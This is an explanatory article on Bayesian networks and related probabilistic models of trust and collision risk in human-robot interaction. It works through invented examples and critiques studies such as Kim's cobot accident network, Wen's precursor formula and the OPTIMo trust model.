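# Bayesian network models of trust and risk in human-robot interaction

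## What is a Bayesian network, and what do trust and risk mean between people and robots?

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work, communicate and share space. A robot beside a person in a warehouse or a hospital has to act on things that its sensors cannot measure directly. It may need to estimate how likely its next movement is to hurt someone, how much the person relies on it, and whether an instruction it has received is sound. Researchers have built probabilistic models for these judgements, which assign a probability to each possibility and update it as evidence comes in. The basic form is the Bayesian network, a graph of variables joined by arrows, and the other models are closely related to it.

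These models are a minority in robotics research on trust. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that proposed and tested a mathematical model of trust. Of these, 54 used only deterministic formulas, typically a weighted sum of performance measures, and 28 used only probabilistic models. Ten papers used Bayesian methods, and 19 used Markov models, which describe how a system moves from one state to the next. Unlike a weighted sum, which produces a single figure for trust, a probabilistic model can also show how uncertain that figure is, which matters when a robot could either act at once or stop and ask.

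### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network has a node for each variable, and an arrow runs from one node, the parent, to another where the first directly influences the second. The arrows may not form a loop. Each node with parents has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of the node's values for every combination of its parents' values. A node without parents needs only a prior, the probability of each value before any evidence. For continuous variables, a formula replaces the table.

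A missing arrow is also an assumption. Once the values of a node's parents are known, the network treats the node as independent of every other variable that does not lie downstream of it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per node:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A Bayesian network can need far fewer probabilities than a full table. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, and a full table needs an entry for each. If no variable has more than three parents, the network needs at most 80 entries.

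Evidence enters through Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence. The rule lets a robot reason against the direction of the arrows, from an effect back to its likely cause. This is the only way to learn about a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Trust is a latent variable because no sensor can measure it, but a camera can record its effects, such as a person taking back the controls.

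### A worked example

The following network is a made-up example, and its numbers are also invented. A person gives a robot an instruction. The person is either reliable or unreliable, the instruction is either correct or wrong, and a sensor either raises a warning about the instruction or doesn't. One arrow runs from the person's reliability to the instruction's correctness, and another runs from correctness to the warning.

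| Node | Given that | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Person is reliable | (no parent) | 0.80 |
| Instruction is correct | the person is reliable | 0.95 |
| Instruction is correct | the person is unreliable | 0.50 |
| Warning appears | the instruction is correct | 0.10 |
| Warning appears | the instruction is wrong | 0.70 |

Before the sensor reports anything, the instruction is correct with probability 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86.

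Now a warning appears. Either the instruction was correct and the alarm false, with probability 0.86 × 0.10 = 0.086, or the instruction was wrong and the alarm justified, with probability 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.098. The overall probability of a warning is the sum of these, 0.184. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the instruction was correct, given the warning, is 0.086 / 0.184, or about 0.47.

One warning therefore lowers the probability that the instruction is correct from very high to slightly under 50%. Before the warning, the instruction was about six times as likely to be correct as wrong. But a warning is seven times as likely when the instruction is wrong, so the two factors nearly cancel.

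The same warning is also evidence about whether the person is reliable. The probability of a warning is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.13 if the person is reliable and 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.40 if not. Weighting these by the priors gives 0.80 × 0.13 = 0.104 and 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.080, which again add up to 0.184. The probability that the person is reliable falls from 0.80 to 0.104 / 0.184, or about 0.57.

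The probability that the person is reliable falls less than the probability that the instruction is correct, because the warning is evidence about the person only through what it indicates about the instruction. If the robot later learns for certain that the instruction was wrong, the probability that the person is reliable drops to 0.04 / 0.14, or about 0.29, and the warning no longer affects it. If the robot learns instead that the instruction was correct, that probability rises to about 0.88 despite the warning. The absence of a warning is also evidence, though weaker. Without a warning, the instruction is correct with probability 0.95 and the person is reliable with probability 0.85.

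These results depend on the arrows as much as on the numbers. Suppose a second sensor with the same table also raised a warning about the same instruction. If the two sensors make errors independently, the probability that the instruction is correct would fall to about 0.11. If both look through the same dirty window, the second warning adds much less evidence, and the network needs another node for the window. Without that node, the robot would give the two warnings far too much weight.

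### Time and action

A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the graph at each time step and adds arrows from one step to the next. In the example, an arrow could run from the person's reliability at the first instruction to their reliability at the second. If reliability never changes, the posterior of 0.57 becomes the new prior. Before any sensor reading, the second instruction then has a 0.75 probability of being correct, compared with 0.86 for the first. A warning about the second instruction too would lower the probability that the person is reliable to about 0.30.

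A transition table can allow for people changing. Suppose that between instructions a reliable person becomes unreliable with probability 0.05 and an unreliable one becomes reliable with probability 0.10. The 0.57 probability that the person is reliable then rises to 0.58 before any new evidence. Without further evidence it would drift towards two thirds, the long-run average for these rates, so the old warning would gradually stop affecting the estimate.

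A Bayesian network produces only probabilities. Whether a robot should carry out an instruction that has a 0.47 chance of being correct also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Adding a node for the robot's action and a table of utilities, which rate how good each outcome is, turns the network into a decision model, often called an influence diagram. For each action, the robot multiplies the utility in every possible state by the probability of that state, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. For a sequence of decisions, the usual tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies the hidden states, the available actions, how each action changes the state, how likely each observation is in each state, and the reward for each action. The robot cannot see the state, which here may be a person's trust, so it chooses actions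 based on its current probabilities over the states and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. The best plan has the highest expected sum of rewards over time, so it can include an action with no immediate reward, such as asking a question whose answer improves later choices.

### Three quantities called trust

In the worked example, "the robot's trust in the person" would be a natural name for the probability that the person is reliable. Some researchers use "trust" this way, but others use it for two quite different things.

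Trust most often means human trust in the robot, which is a person's expectation that the robot will do its task well enough to be relied on when something is at stake. The robot can at best estimate this trust. Vinanzi and colleagues use the term "natural trust" for cases where a robot makes such an estimate, and "artificial trust" for cases where the robot itself trusts. When the robot trusts a person, this artificial trust is robot trust in the human, meaning the robot's estimate of the probability that the person's information or instruction is correct and well meant. Robot trust in the human has had less attention. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) remarked that few studies had made the robot the trustor (the party that trusts) and the human the trustee (the party that is trusted).

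Machine confidence is a third quantity, the robot's estimate that its own operation is safe. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, defines trust for a humanoid factory robot as T(t) = 1 − P(t), where P(t) is the estimated probability of an accident at time t. Wen calls this the inverse of the accident probability, though strictly it is the complement, and makes clear that it is an internal variable of the machine, not a human attitude. The definition involves no other person and leaves out the severity of an accident, so a one per cent chance of dropping a screwdriver and a one per cent chance of falling on a worker give the same T.

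The three numbers can differ. For example, a worker who has watched a robot carry boxes for a month without a mishap may have high trust in it and stand within reach of its arm. The robot's record of her instructions may still be poor, and the robot may have just slipped, lowering its machine confidence. Raising her trust at that moment would do harm, which is one reason to check who is trusting whom in any result about "trust".

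### Why definitions of trust mention risk

*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) reports that the field has no settled definition even of human trust in robots. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) examined 34 articles on the subject and found that ten gave no definition and about as many made up their own. (Their preprint needs some caution, since its introduction contains a stray paragraph about forecasting shop sales.) The definitions that researchers do share have vulnerability in common. In one influential version, trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. In another, from work on automation, it is an attitude towards an agent's help in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

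Vulnerability separates trust from prediction. Someone can predict that a colleague will take the stairs without trusting her to do so, because they lose nothing if she doesn't. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, replace vulnerability with risk because a robot can compute risk. They define trust as the belief, held by a trustor who has put something at risk, that the trustee will act to reduce that risk. This belief can be a probability, so the definition suits Bayesian models.

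They calculate risk by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the products. Their recurring example is the trust fall, a game in which one player leans backwards and another catches her. The catcher's strength and attention affect the probability of a fall, while the ground affects the loss. With the same catcher and the same chance of failure, the player's risk is much greater over broken glass than over grass. A model that included only the trustee's character would miss this difference. The player then weighs the risk against her own aversion to risk, which may be stronger if someone has recently dropped her.

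An earlier report by Wagner and Robinette, in *Towards Robots that Trust*, derives from the definition a set of conditions for deciding whether a situation demands trust. Their example is an investment game. An investor can keep 10 units, or hand them to a trustee who will receive three times the amount and may return half of it or nothing. The investor thus ends with 15 if the trustee honours the trust, 0 if the trustee breaks it, and 10 if there is no investment. The conditions are these:

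1. The trustee does not act before the trustor. Otherwise the trustor would know the result and run no risk.
2. If the trustor takes the trusting action, the outcome depends on the trustee. The difference, here 15 − 0, must exceed a constant ε₁, the smallest loss that would influence the trustor's decision.
3. If the trustor takes the other action, the outcome does not depend on the trustee. The difference, here 10 − 10, must stay below a second constant ε₂.
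4. For the trustor, honoured trust is worth more than no trust, and no trust is worth more than broken trust: 15 > 10 > 0.
5. The trustor believes that the trustee will honour the trust with a probability above some constant k.

The second, third and fourth conditions concern the payoffs. The fifth concerns what the trustor believes about the trustee, and a Bayesian network could supply that belief as a probability. Wagner and Robinette don't set values for the constants and expect them to differ from one trustor to another. An investor who cared only about expected money would set k at two thirds, since 15p exceeds 10 only when p is above two thirds. A more cautious investor would set k higher. The 2018 article lists four conditions because it treats the first as a precondition.

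A robot could use these conditions to notice that it is about to rely on a person, or that a person is taking a risk by relying on it. In either case, the robot first needs a table of payoffs, and building one from a live scene is a substantial problem in itself.

### Two tests of the conditions

Wagner and Robinette tested whether people's judgments of trust match the conditions for trust. In the first test, 128 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each read twelve short stories about two characters, Alice and Bob. Each story was about an investment, directions for a journey, or hiring an employee. It described the four possible outcomes and ended with a decision, and readers then agreed or disagreed that the decision showed trust. In pilot studies, words like "invest" had led some readers to see trust whatever the payoffs, so the final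 stories used "performing an action" instead.

Across 1,536 answers, the correlation between the conditions and the readers' judgements was 0.592, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. (The 2018 article reports 1,920 answers for the same study, but 128 people judging twelve stories each would give 1,536.) When the conditions were satisfied, readers said there was trust in 92.8% of answers, but when the conditions were not satisfied, they denied it in only 66.4%.

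Readers' answers differed most from the theory in stories where Alice would do well if Bob performed well and badly if he did not, whatever she decided. Alice has no safe option in these stories, so the third condition fails and under the theory she does not trust Bob. Only 35.9% of answers agreed with this. Many readers explained that she was relying on Bob and so trusted him. This looks like a real difference between the definition and ordinary usage, although the paper suggests that phrases such as "performs well" may have made it larger. The difference could matter in practice, because a patient who cannot refuse a robot's help does not meet the conditions but may well say that she trusts the robot.

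Those stories had no robot, but the second test offered 120 online participants a robot guide to the exit of a simulated building. In one version, walls hid the exit, and participants learned that people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad one typically died, and about half of those without a robot survived. In the other version, the exit was in plain view and people typically survived whatever they chose. Half of the robots guided well and half badly. Participants then reported whether they had trusted the robot.

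Wagner and Robinette counted the conditions as met only when a participant both faced the walled maze and chose the robot, which 50 people did. Of these, 74.0% reported trust, compared with 32.9% of the other 70. The correlation between meeting the conditions and reporting trust was 0.406 this time. The quality of the guidance was not significantly associated with whether participants reported trust.

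The counting method weakens the result as evidence about payoffs. Since 76.7% of all participants chose the robot, the comparison group must have contained about 42 people who used it in the open maze and 28 who did not use it at all. People who have just turned down a robot will tend to say they did not trust it, whatever the stakes, so some of the 0.406 may come from the choice itself. Comparing only robot users would have been a cleaner test. There was also a bias toward reporting trust. Nine people said they trusted a robot that had moved away from a visible exit and then stopped, which the paper attributes to a wish to give the agreeable answer.

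Wagner and Robinette follow a convention from the behavioural sciences that counts any correlation above 0.30 as strong. Squaring the two correlations, however, shows that the conditions account for only about a third of the variation in the first set of judgements and a sixth in the second. Wagner and Robinette add that their participants all came from one online population, made one-off decisions and were never in danger, and they do not claim to have found a general truth about trust.

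## How does a robot estimate the risk of harming someone?

Multiplying each loss by its probability gives a measure of risk, but the probabilities are hard to estimate for robots that work beside people because few injuries are on record. Before installation, an employer or regulator wants to know how many accidents a workplace is likely to have in a year, which a Bayesian network can estimate from surveys and accident reports. Once the robot is running, its controller needs an estimate of the danger in the next second, which a Bayesian network can calculate from camera and joint sensor data.

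Safety standards already provide ways to assess and limit risk without a Bayesian network. Under ISO 12100 and ISO/TR 14121-2, a designer rates how severe and how probable each harm is and combines the ratings in a matrix or a score. For collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 describe four ways of operating safely. The robot can stop when someone enters a set area, slow down as a person approaches, move only when a person guides it by hand, or limit its force so that a collision causes no injury. Fixed limits are easy to inspect, but they stay the same whether a worker is watching the robot or facing away.

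### Planning a workplace before installation

Research on cobot safety has mostly taken a technical perspective, according to Berx, Decré and colleagues (2022) in *Identification and classification of risk factors for human-robot collaboration*. Kim's master's thesis, *The risk analysis for the introduction of collaborative robots* (2020), gave more attention to people and companies. Kim used a Bayesian network to estimate the annual probability of an accident in Korean manufacturing when one worker shares a cell with one, two or three cobots. The estimate covers cobots that stop or slow down near people, and it does not include the severity of an accident.

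The network calculates the probability of an accident from three kinds of error, which depend on eight causes. Human error depends on safety training, the type of task, risk assessment and proper installation. Organisational error depends on safety management, the chief executive's interest in safety and company size. Technical error depends on system reliability, risk assessment and proper installation. The network also includes the employer's decision on how many cobots to buy and the government's decision on whether to certify each installation.

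| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace carries out risk assessments | 0.833 | national survey, 2015 |
| Installation is proper | 0.903 | national survey, 2015 |
| Workers receive regular safety training | 0.699 | study of workplaces with industrial robots, 2012 |
| Task is routine | 0.93 | assumption |
| Human error under the best conditions | 0.003 | general rate for a single act |
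| Increase in human error from each bad condition | 0.05 | notional |
| Increase in technical error from an unreliable system | 0.80 | notional |
| Human error was present, given an accident | 13/27 | reports on fatal accidents |
| Accident, before any evidence | 0.0054 | national accident rate, 2018 |

The survey figures describe Korean workplaces in general, and Kim assumed that they hold for those with cobots. The notional values came from the literature and from Kim's ten years in occupational safety. For human error, Kim took a textbook's figure that about 20% of robot accidents result from it, and divided the 20% equally among the four causes. But the share of accidents that involve an error is not the probability of an error under bad conditions. The share was also higher, at 48%, among the fatal accidents in the same thesis.

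Those accidents involved conventional industrial robots, since cobot accidents were too scarce to use. Kim had 28 reports from 2009 to 2018 and could classify 27 of them by the state of the safety fence and its interlock, a device that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Kim counted an accident as human error if both were in order, organisational error if either was missing, and technical error if the interlock was badly installed. With so few cases, the 48% for human error has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 31% to 66%. The figure also may not apply to cobots, because injuries beside them may differ from deaths inside robot cages.

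Kim estimated the probability of an accident from the errors with a naive Bayes calculation, which treats the three errors as independent of each other once it is known whether an accident occurred. When only a human error occurs, the product for an accident is 0.4815 × 0.8148 × 0.6667 × 0.0054 = 0.00141, where the second and third factors are the probabilities that the other two errors were absent. The product for no accident is 0.00886, so the probability of an accident is 0.00141 / (0.00141 + 0.00886), or about 14%.

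The network gave an annual accident probability of 0.66% with one cobot and no certification. Certification lowered this to 0.52%, while three cobots without certification raised it to 1.54%. Kim considered the network validated because the 0.66% matched the 2018 accident rate for all Korean manufacturing.

The match depends on an arithmetic mistake. For the case with no errors, the thesis gives an accident probability of 0.00000006, but its formula and inputs give about 0.0017. The other seven entries in the table are correct. Since the no-error case has a probability of about 84%, correcting its entry raises the result by nearly 0.15 percentage points, to about 0.8%.

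Even an exact match would have been weak evidence, because Kim had used the national accident rate as the prior, so the output was likely to be close to it however dangerous cobots really are. The manufacturing rate also covers accidents of every kind, and over ten years industrial robots caused only 350 of 261,201 recorded injuries, about one in 750. If a single cobot added a 0.66% chance of an accident to a worker's usual risk, her total risk would be about double the average. A proper comparison would need the injury rate among people who work with robots, but Kim could not find out how many there were.

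The network also mixes units. It treats the human error rate of 0.003 per act as if it covered a whole year, as the accident rate does. At that error rate, someone who performs a thousand acts has a 95% chance of making at least one error.

Kim also varied each cause in turn. Apart from system reliability, improper installation had the largest effect, raising the accident probability to 1.97%. Missing risk assessment raised it to 1.85% and poor training to 1.30%. This ranking is largely a result of how Kim drew the network, because all three causes add the same notional 0.05 to human error, but only installation and risk assessment also add to technical error. The accident reports are stronger evidence for certifying installations than this ranking, since a fence or interlock was missing or badly installed in 14 of the 28 cases.

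Sivitski and Põdra (2025), in *Risk assessment of machinery supported by the Bayesian approach*, propose a similar network for designers who must comply with the European Union's new Machinery Regulation from 2027. It combines component failure, the probability and severity of harm, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Their example uses only illustrative numbers, but it shows how easy it is to misread a network. Sivitski and Põdra compare 0.00108 for a failing component with 0.3078 for a sound one, a ratio of nearly 300. Each figure is the probability of one complete combination of states, so part of the gap exists because sound components are more common. Averaged over both states of the harm node, the same tables give a probability of acceptable risk of about 23% with a failing component and 84% with a sound one, a ratio of less than four.

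### Estimating danger while the robot moves

To decide whether to slow down, a robot's controller needs an estimate of the current risk, not a yearly average. In 2016 Dittrich and Woern published a Bayesian network for adapting a robot's activity to the current risk. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl et al., 2025) describes the network as using fuzzy logic to combine information about individual body parts with facts about the whole situation, such as the person's attention or posture. Fuzzy logic allows a description like "attentive" to be true to a degree.

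Combining the two kinds of information lets the network account for attention when it estimates the risk from a nearby hand. In an example with invented numbers, a hand has a 0.02 probability of entering the robot's path in the next second if the person is attentive and 0.20 if she is not. If the camera image gives a 0.9 probability that she is attentive, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038. If she turns her head and the probability of attention falls to 0.3, the result rises to 0.146, although her hand has not moved. If the camera loses sight of her face, the network can use a prior for attention and still produce an estimate.

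Katranis and colleagues list the 2016 network as related work but base their own method on two deterministic measures of danger. *Bayesian Intention for Enhanced Human Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a Bayesian network that uses similar evidence, the orientation of the head and the orientation and movement of the hand, to predict what a person intends to do. The robot then treats the predicted movement as a virtual obstacle and plans around it.

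The planner in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (2021) comes closer to estimating risk. It has a latent variable for whether a person is aware of the danger. At each step the robot predicts the person's next action and future positions, and uses the positions to calculate the probability of a collision over the next few moments. It then chooses its next action and whether to switch on a danger signal. After seeing what the person does, it updates the probability that she is aware. In one simulation the person is a pedestrian crossing a street.

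Both methods have a practical advantage over estimating injury directly. A robot can check its prediction of where someone will reach or walk within seconds, so it can collect thousands of tests in a working day. *A Proactive Strategy for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanderud, Thomessen and colleagues, 2015) uses similarly plentiful data, mapping the space the operator has occupied in the past to estimate where a person is likely to be. The model then adds the severity of a possible collision, which must come from another source because records of a person's movements don't show how badly a collision would hurt.

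### Doing without a network

Katranis and colleagues calculate a hazard score between 0 and 1 for each moment. They start from a standard definition of risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, but then leave out the probabilities. Three measurements determine the score:

- **Distance:** the indicator is 1 when the person is at or inside the minimum safe distance, which must be at least the robot's speed multiplied by its stopping time. Beyond that distance it falls as e^(−α(d − d_min)), where d is the distance, d_min the safe minimum and α the steepness. It is 0 outside the robot's reach.
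- **Velocity:** three quarters of the indicator depend on the square of the speed above a threshold, typically 250 mm per second. The remaining quarter depends on direction and is largest when the robot moves straight towards the person.
- **Head position:** the indicator is 1 − e^(−(φ/c)²), where φ is the angle between the person's head and the robot's gripper and c sets how fast the indicator rises. It is 0 when the person faces the gripper and close to 1 at a right angle.

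The total is a weighted average in which head position counts double:

R = (r_distance + r_velocity + 2 × r_head) / 4

It drops to zero if the robot is out of reach or moving below the speed threshold.

A safety engineer can inspect and adjust each of these functions, and doesn't need a large set of labelled examples to train a model. If the score rises, the engineer can see why from the three indicators. In *Towards a Modular Human-Robot Safety Control System Using Petri Nets*, Kranz, Schirmer and colleagues (2024) also calculate a running risk indicator without a Bayesian network. They use a Petri net, a diagram of states and transitions, to track what the person and the robot are doing at each stage of an assembly task.

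However, the weighted average can give similar scores to situations with very different risks, which is a serious weakness. If a robot is moving at full speed straight towards a person who is watching it from inside the minimum distance, distance and velocity are both 1 and head position is 0, so the total is 0.5. If the robot is barely above the speed threshold and moving away from a person who is near the edge of its reach and looking elsewhere, distance and velocity are close to 0 and head position is close to 1, so the total is again about 0.5. Most people would call the first situation much more dangerous. A conditional probability table could distinguish the two, but someone would have to fill in an entry for each combination.

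The score is also not a probability. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of such moments end in harm, so nobody can multiply it by the cost of an injury or compare it with an accident rate. It also doesn't measure uncertainty, so a blurred camera image and a clear one can give the same score. Katranis and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty in future work.

The evaluation compares two recordings of a cobot handing an object to a person, one labelled dangerous and the other not. The velocity indicator was nearly identical in both, with a maximum of about 0.55. The distance indicator stayed high for longer in the dangerous recording. The head position indicator, which carries half of the total weight, differed most. It stayed near its maximum in the dangerous recording, where the operator was looking away, and near zero in the other. The test confirms that the method detects a turned head,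 but it can't show whether a turned head deserves half the weight, because that depends on accident data and neither recording contains an accident.

### Counting warning signs in humanoids

Humanoid robots bring a further hazard, since they can lose their balance and fall on someone. Wen estimates the probability of an accident by counting precursors, small deviations such as a slipping foot or a shaky grip. The model is not a Bayesian network. It has no graph and no conditional probability tables, only one formula, which Wen calls logistic-exponential:

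P(t) = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Here m is the number of distinct types of precursor, and q is how often precursors occur within a time window. The denominator makes the probability climb steeply once m approaches the threshold b, and the parameter a sets the steepness. The numerator rises towards 1 as q increases, at a rate set by c.

Wen simulates a fall with a = 1.6, b = 2 and c = 1.2. A foot slips at the start, the torso twists after 0.48 seconds, and the centre of mass moves outside the stability margin after 1.12 seconds. With the first two precursors, m and q are both 2. The numerator is 1 − e^(−2.4) = 0.909 and the denominator is 2, so P is 0.45 (the paper gives 0.46). P is 0.12 with the first precursor alone and 0.81 with all three, so Wen's trust value, one minus P, falls from 0.88 to 0.19. When trust is below 0.3, the robot cancels its next step, extends its arms, stiffens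 its joints and locks its balance. This prevented the fall in the simulation, but Wen claims no experimental validation.

With two types of precursor, P can never exceed 0.5 however often they recur, so trust can't fall below the 0.5 threshold. The protective response always has to wait for a third type, which in the simulated fall is the centre of mass leaving the stability margin. Wen reports that changing b by one preserves the model's qualitative behaviour, but with b = 1 the robot would already react to the second type, and with b = 3 it would not react even to the third.

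Wen studied 126 events from 48 research publications, 15 industrial demonstration reports and 63 online videos. Two coders, one of them Wen, identified 241 precursors, of which 29% concerned motion or balance and 23% concerned handling objects. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more precursors overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. This supports the idea that combinations of signs matter, but the response requires three precursors. If about 92 events had at least two precursors each, at most 57 could have had three or more, so the response would never have started in more than half of the events.

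The 73% is also the probability of overlapping precursors given an accident, but a robot needs the reverse, the probability of an accident given overlapping precursors. To calculate that, Wen would need to know how often robots slip and twist without anything going wrong, and the dataset contains only hazardous events. Suppose that an accident occurs in one second out of 100,000 and that overlapping precursors appear in 1% of ordinary seconds. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an accident given overlapping precursors would then be about 0.07%, compared with the formula's 45%. These rates are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on data that nobody has collected.

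The formula has no decay that reduces the influence of old signals, although Wen describes its exponential part that way. Time does not appear on the right-hand side, and the exponential term increases with q, so it describes a count approaching its ceiling. A precursor keeps its full influence until it leaves the time window, then loses all of it at once. Decay would require weighting each precursor by its age. For example, if the weight of a single slip fell from 1 to 0.5 over one second, with m held at 1, the probability would fall smoothly from 0.12 to 0.08.

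The name "trust" is also hard to justify. Trust here is one minus P, which adds no information to P, so a rule to act when trust falls below 0.3 is the same as a rule to act when the accident probability exceeds 0.7. This is a pre-coded threshold rule, although Wen says the approach needs none. The variable involves no other person and includes no record of past performance. It is also a poor measure of the machine's confidence, because it doesn't reflect how good the evidence is. When q is zero, P is zero and trust is exactly 1, even if the sensors have simply missed a slip. "Estimated probability of safe operation" would be a more accurate name, and it would make clear that the estimate needs checking.

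### Checking the probability of a rare event

The direct way to check a risk estimate is to count accidents. A researcher would need about 11,000 worker-years of observation to measure an annual accident probability near 0.66% to within 0.15 percentage points, which is about the size of the correction to Kim's result. A record with no accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After 10,000 hours without an injury, the 95% upper limit on the injury rate is still about 3 in 10,000 hours. For someone working 2,000 hours a year, that could mean an injury about every 20 months.

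Running estimates are also hard to check, because a robot that acts on its estimate changes the outcome. If Wen's robot locks its balance at an accident probability of 0.81 and nobody gets hurt, the robot may have prevented an accident, or there may have been no accident to prevent. Researchers can find out which by running the same situation in a simulator or with a test dummy while the robot's response is switched off, but the result depends on how well the simulator or dummy matches a real workplace.

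Close approaches are far more common than injuries, so they are a more practical way to test a model of danger. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* describes a method that starts with a conventional risk assessment and then uses sensors to measure the distances between points on the person and the robot. Over many task cycles with different people, the measurements show when small distances are normal, as in a handover, and when they probably come from unintended use. A model could forecast these unintended approaches, and its forecasts could be checked many times a day. Of a large number of moments given a 5% probability, about one in twenty should be followed by an unintended close approach. Estimating how many close approaches end in injury would still require collision tests or accident records.

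## How does a robot infer how much a person trusts it?

Evidence about a person's trust can appear every few seconds, whereas injuries are much less frequent. A supervisor may take over the controls, watch closely, or look away and do something else. A robot can record this behaviour and infer the level of trust that probably caused it.

### From one intervention to an estimate

In an invented example, a person's trust in a robot is low, medium or high, with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. In any short period, she takes over the controls with probability 0.8 if her trust is low, 0.4 if it is medium and 0.1 if it is high. If she takes over, multiplying each prior by the matching takeover probability gives 0.16, 0.20 and 0.03, which add up to 0.39. Dividing each product by that sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.41, 0.51 and 0.08.

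The intervention doubles the probability of low trust and makes high trust unlikely, but medium trust is still the most likely level. The probability of medium trust barely changes because the chance that someone with medium trust intervenes (0.4) is close to the average over all three levels (0.39).

Suppose she leaves the robot alone in the next period, and her trust can't have changed in between. The probabilities become 0.18, 0.67 and 0.15. These also apply to the first period, so the robot's original estimate of 0.41 for low trust was too high in hindsight. Estimating trust from the evidence so far is called filtering, while smoothing also uses later evidence. A robot that has to react at once can only filter, but smoothing is useful for fitting a model to a recording afterwards.

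### How OPTIMo works

A realistic model must let trust change over time, and it needs a source for numbers like 0.8 and 0.4. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, is a dynamic Bayesian network that meets both requirements. It models the trust of a person who supervises one robot and sometimes takes over from it. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes the model in full. Xu and Gregory Dudek first published it in 2015.

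OPTIMo divides time into windows, typically of three seconds. Trust in window k, written t_k, ranges from 0 (complete distrust) to 1 (absolute trust). The robot represents its belief about t_k as a histogram with 300 bars. In each window, OPTIMo first shifts and spreads the histogram according to the robot's performance. It then shrinks the bars for trust levels that fit the person's behaviour badly.

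The first step uses the transition equation, which gives the expected trust μ_k:

μ_k = t_(k−1) + ω_tb + ω_tp p_k + ω_td (p_k − p_(k−1))

Actual trust follows a normal distribution around μ_k with standard deviation σ_t, cut off at 0 and 1. The robot's measure of its own performance, p_k, is based on how often its software managed to produce a steering command. (The thesis's examples only make sense if a p_k of 1 means success, although it at one point defines p_k as the share of failures.) The weight ω_tb is a constant drift in the person's trust, ω_tp is the effect of current performance, and ω_td is the effect of a change in performance. Xu included the last term because several people said their trust changed when the robot did something unpredictable.

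The second step uses the intervention equation:

P(i_k = 1) = S(ω_ib + ω_it t_k + ω_id (t_k − t_(k−1)) + ω_ie e_k)

The function S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and i_k is 1 if the person takes over at any time in the window. The weight ω_ib represents the person's habit of intervening, which Xu describes as a predisposition to micromanage. The weights ω_it and ω_id apply to the level of trust and its latest change. The variable e_k is 1 when the person has an outside reason to steer, such as sending the robot along a new route, and ω_ie is its weight.

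Xu reports the fitted weights for one participant, who was supervising a simulated drone:

| Weight | What it multiplies | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| ω_tb | nothing (constant drift) | −0.0089 |
| ω_tp | current performance | 0.0153 |
| ω_td | change in performance | 0.0029 |
| ω_ib | nothing (habit) | 131.2 |
| ω_it | level of trust | −157.1 |
| ω_id | change in trust | −9,887 |
| ω_ie | outside reason to steer | 83.84 |

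When the drone keeps performing well, this participant's expected trust rises by 0.0153 − 0.0089 = 0.0064 per window. The first failed window lowers it by 0.0118, and each further one by 0.0089.

If trust is steady at 0.80 and there is no outside reason to steer, the intervention equation gives a probability of intervention of S(5.5), or 99.6%. At a steady 0.87, the probability is only 0.4%. Falling trust has an even stronger effect, since a drop of 0.004 in one window makes an intervention almost certain even near full trust. Such steep curves probably overstate how predictable the participant was. In later sessions, OPTIMo predicted interventions correctly in 72% of windows.

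OPTIMo also infers trust from participants' own reports. Participants occasionally rate their trust on a scale, and the model treats each rating as true trust plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. They can also press a button to report that their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Because people admitted to pressing buttons hastily, the equation for these reports includes a probability of pressing the wrong one.

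Sometimes the evidence conflicts, for example when the robot keeps failing but its supervisor keeps reporting more trust. She may really trust it, or she may not be paying attention. The histogram of the robot's estimate of her trust can then have two peaks.

All of OPTIMo's weights stay fixed however long the person and robot have worked together, so it predicts that the hundredth failure will lower trust as much as the first. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) criticises dynamic Bayesian networks for not describing how trust stabilises over repeated collaborations, and instead uses a model based on counts of good and bad experiences.

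### Fitting the model to one person

OPTIMo starts without knowing the person's trust or the model's weights, though either would be easy to estimate if the other were known. Xu therefore used hard expectation maximisation, which begins with random weights and smooths the whole recording to get an expected value of trust in each window. It then treats those values as true, finds the weights that fit them best, and repeats both steps until the weights settle. Xu ran this from several random starting points because a single run can settle on a poor solution. The method also tended to make σ_t too small, which would make the model overconfident, so Xu set σ_t by hand.

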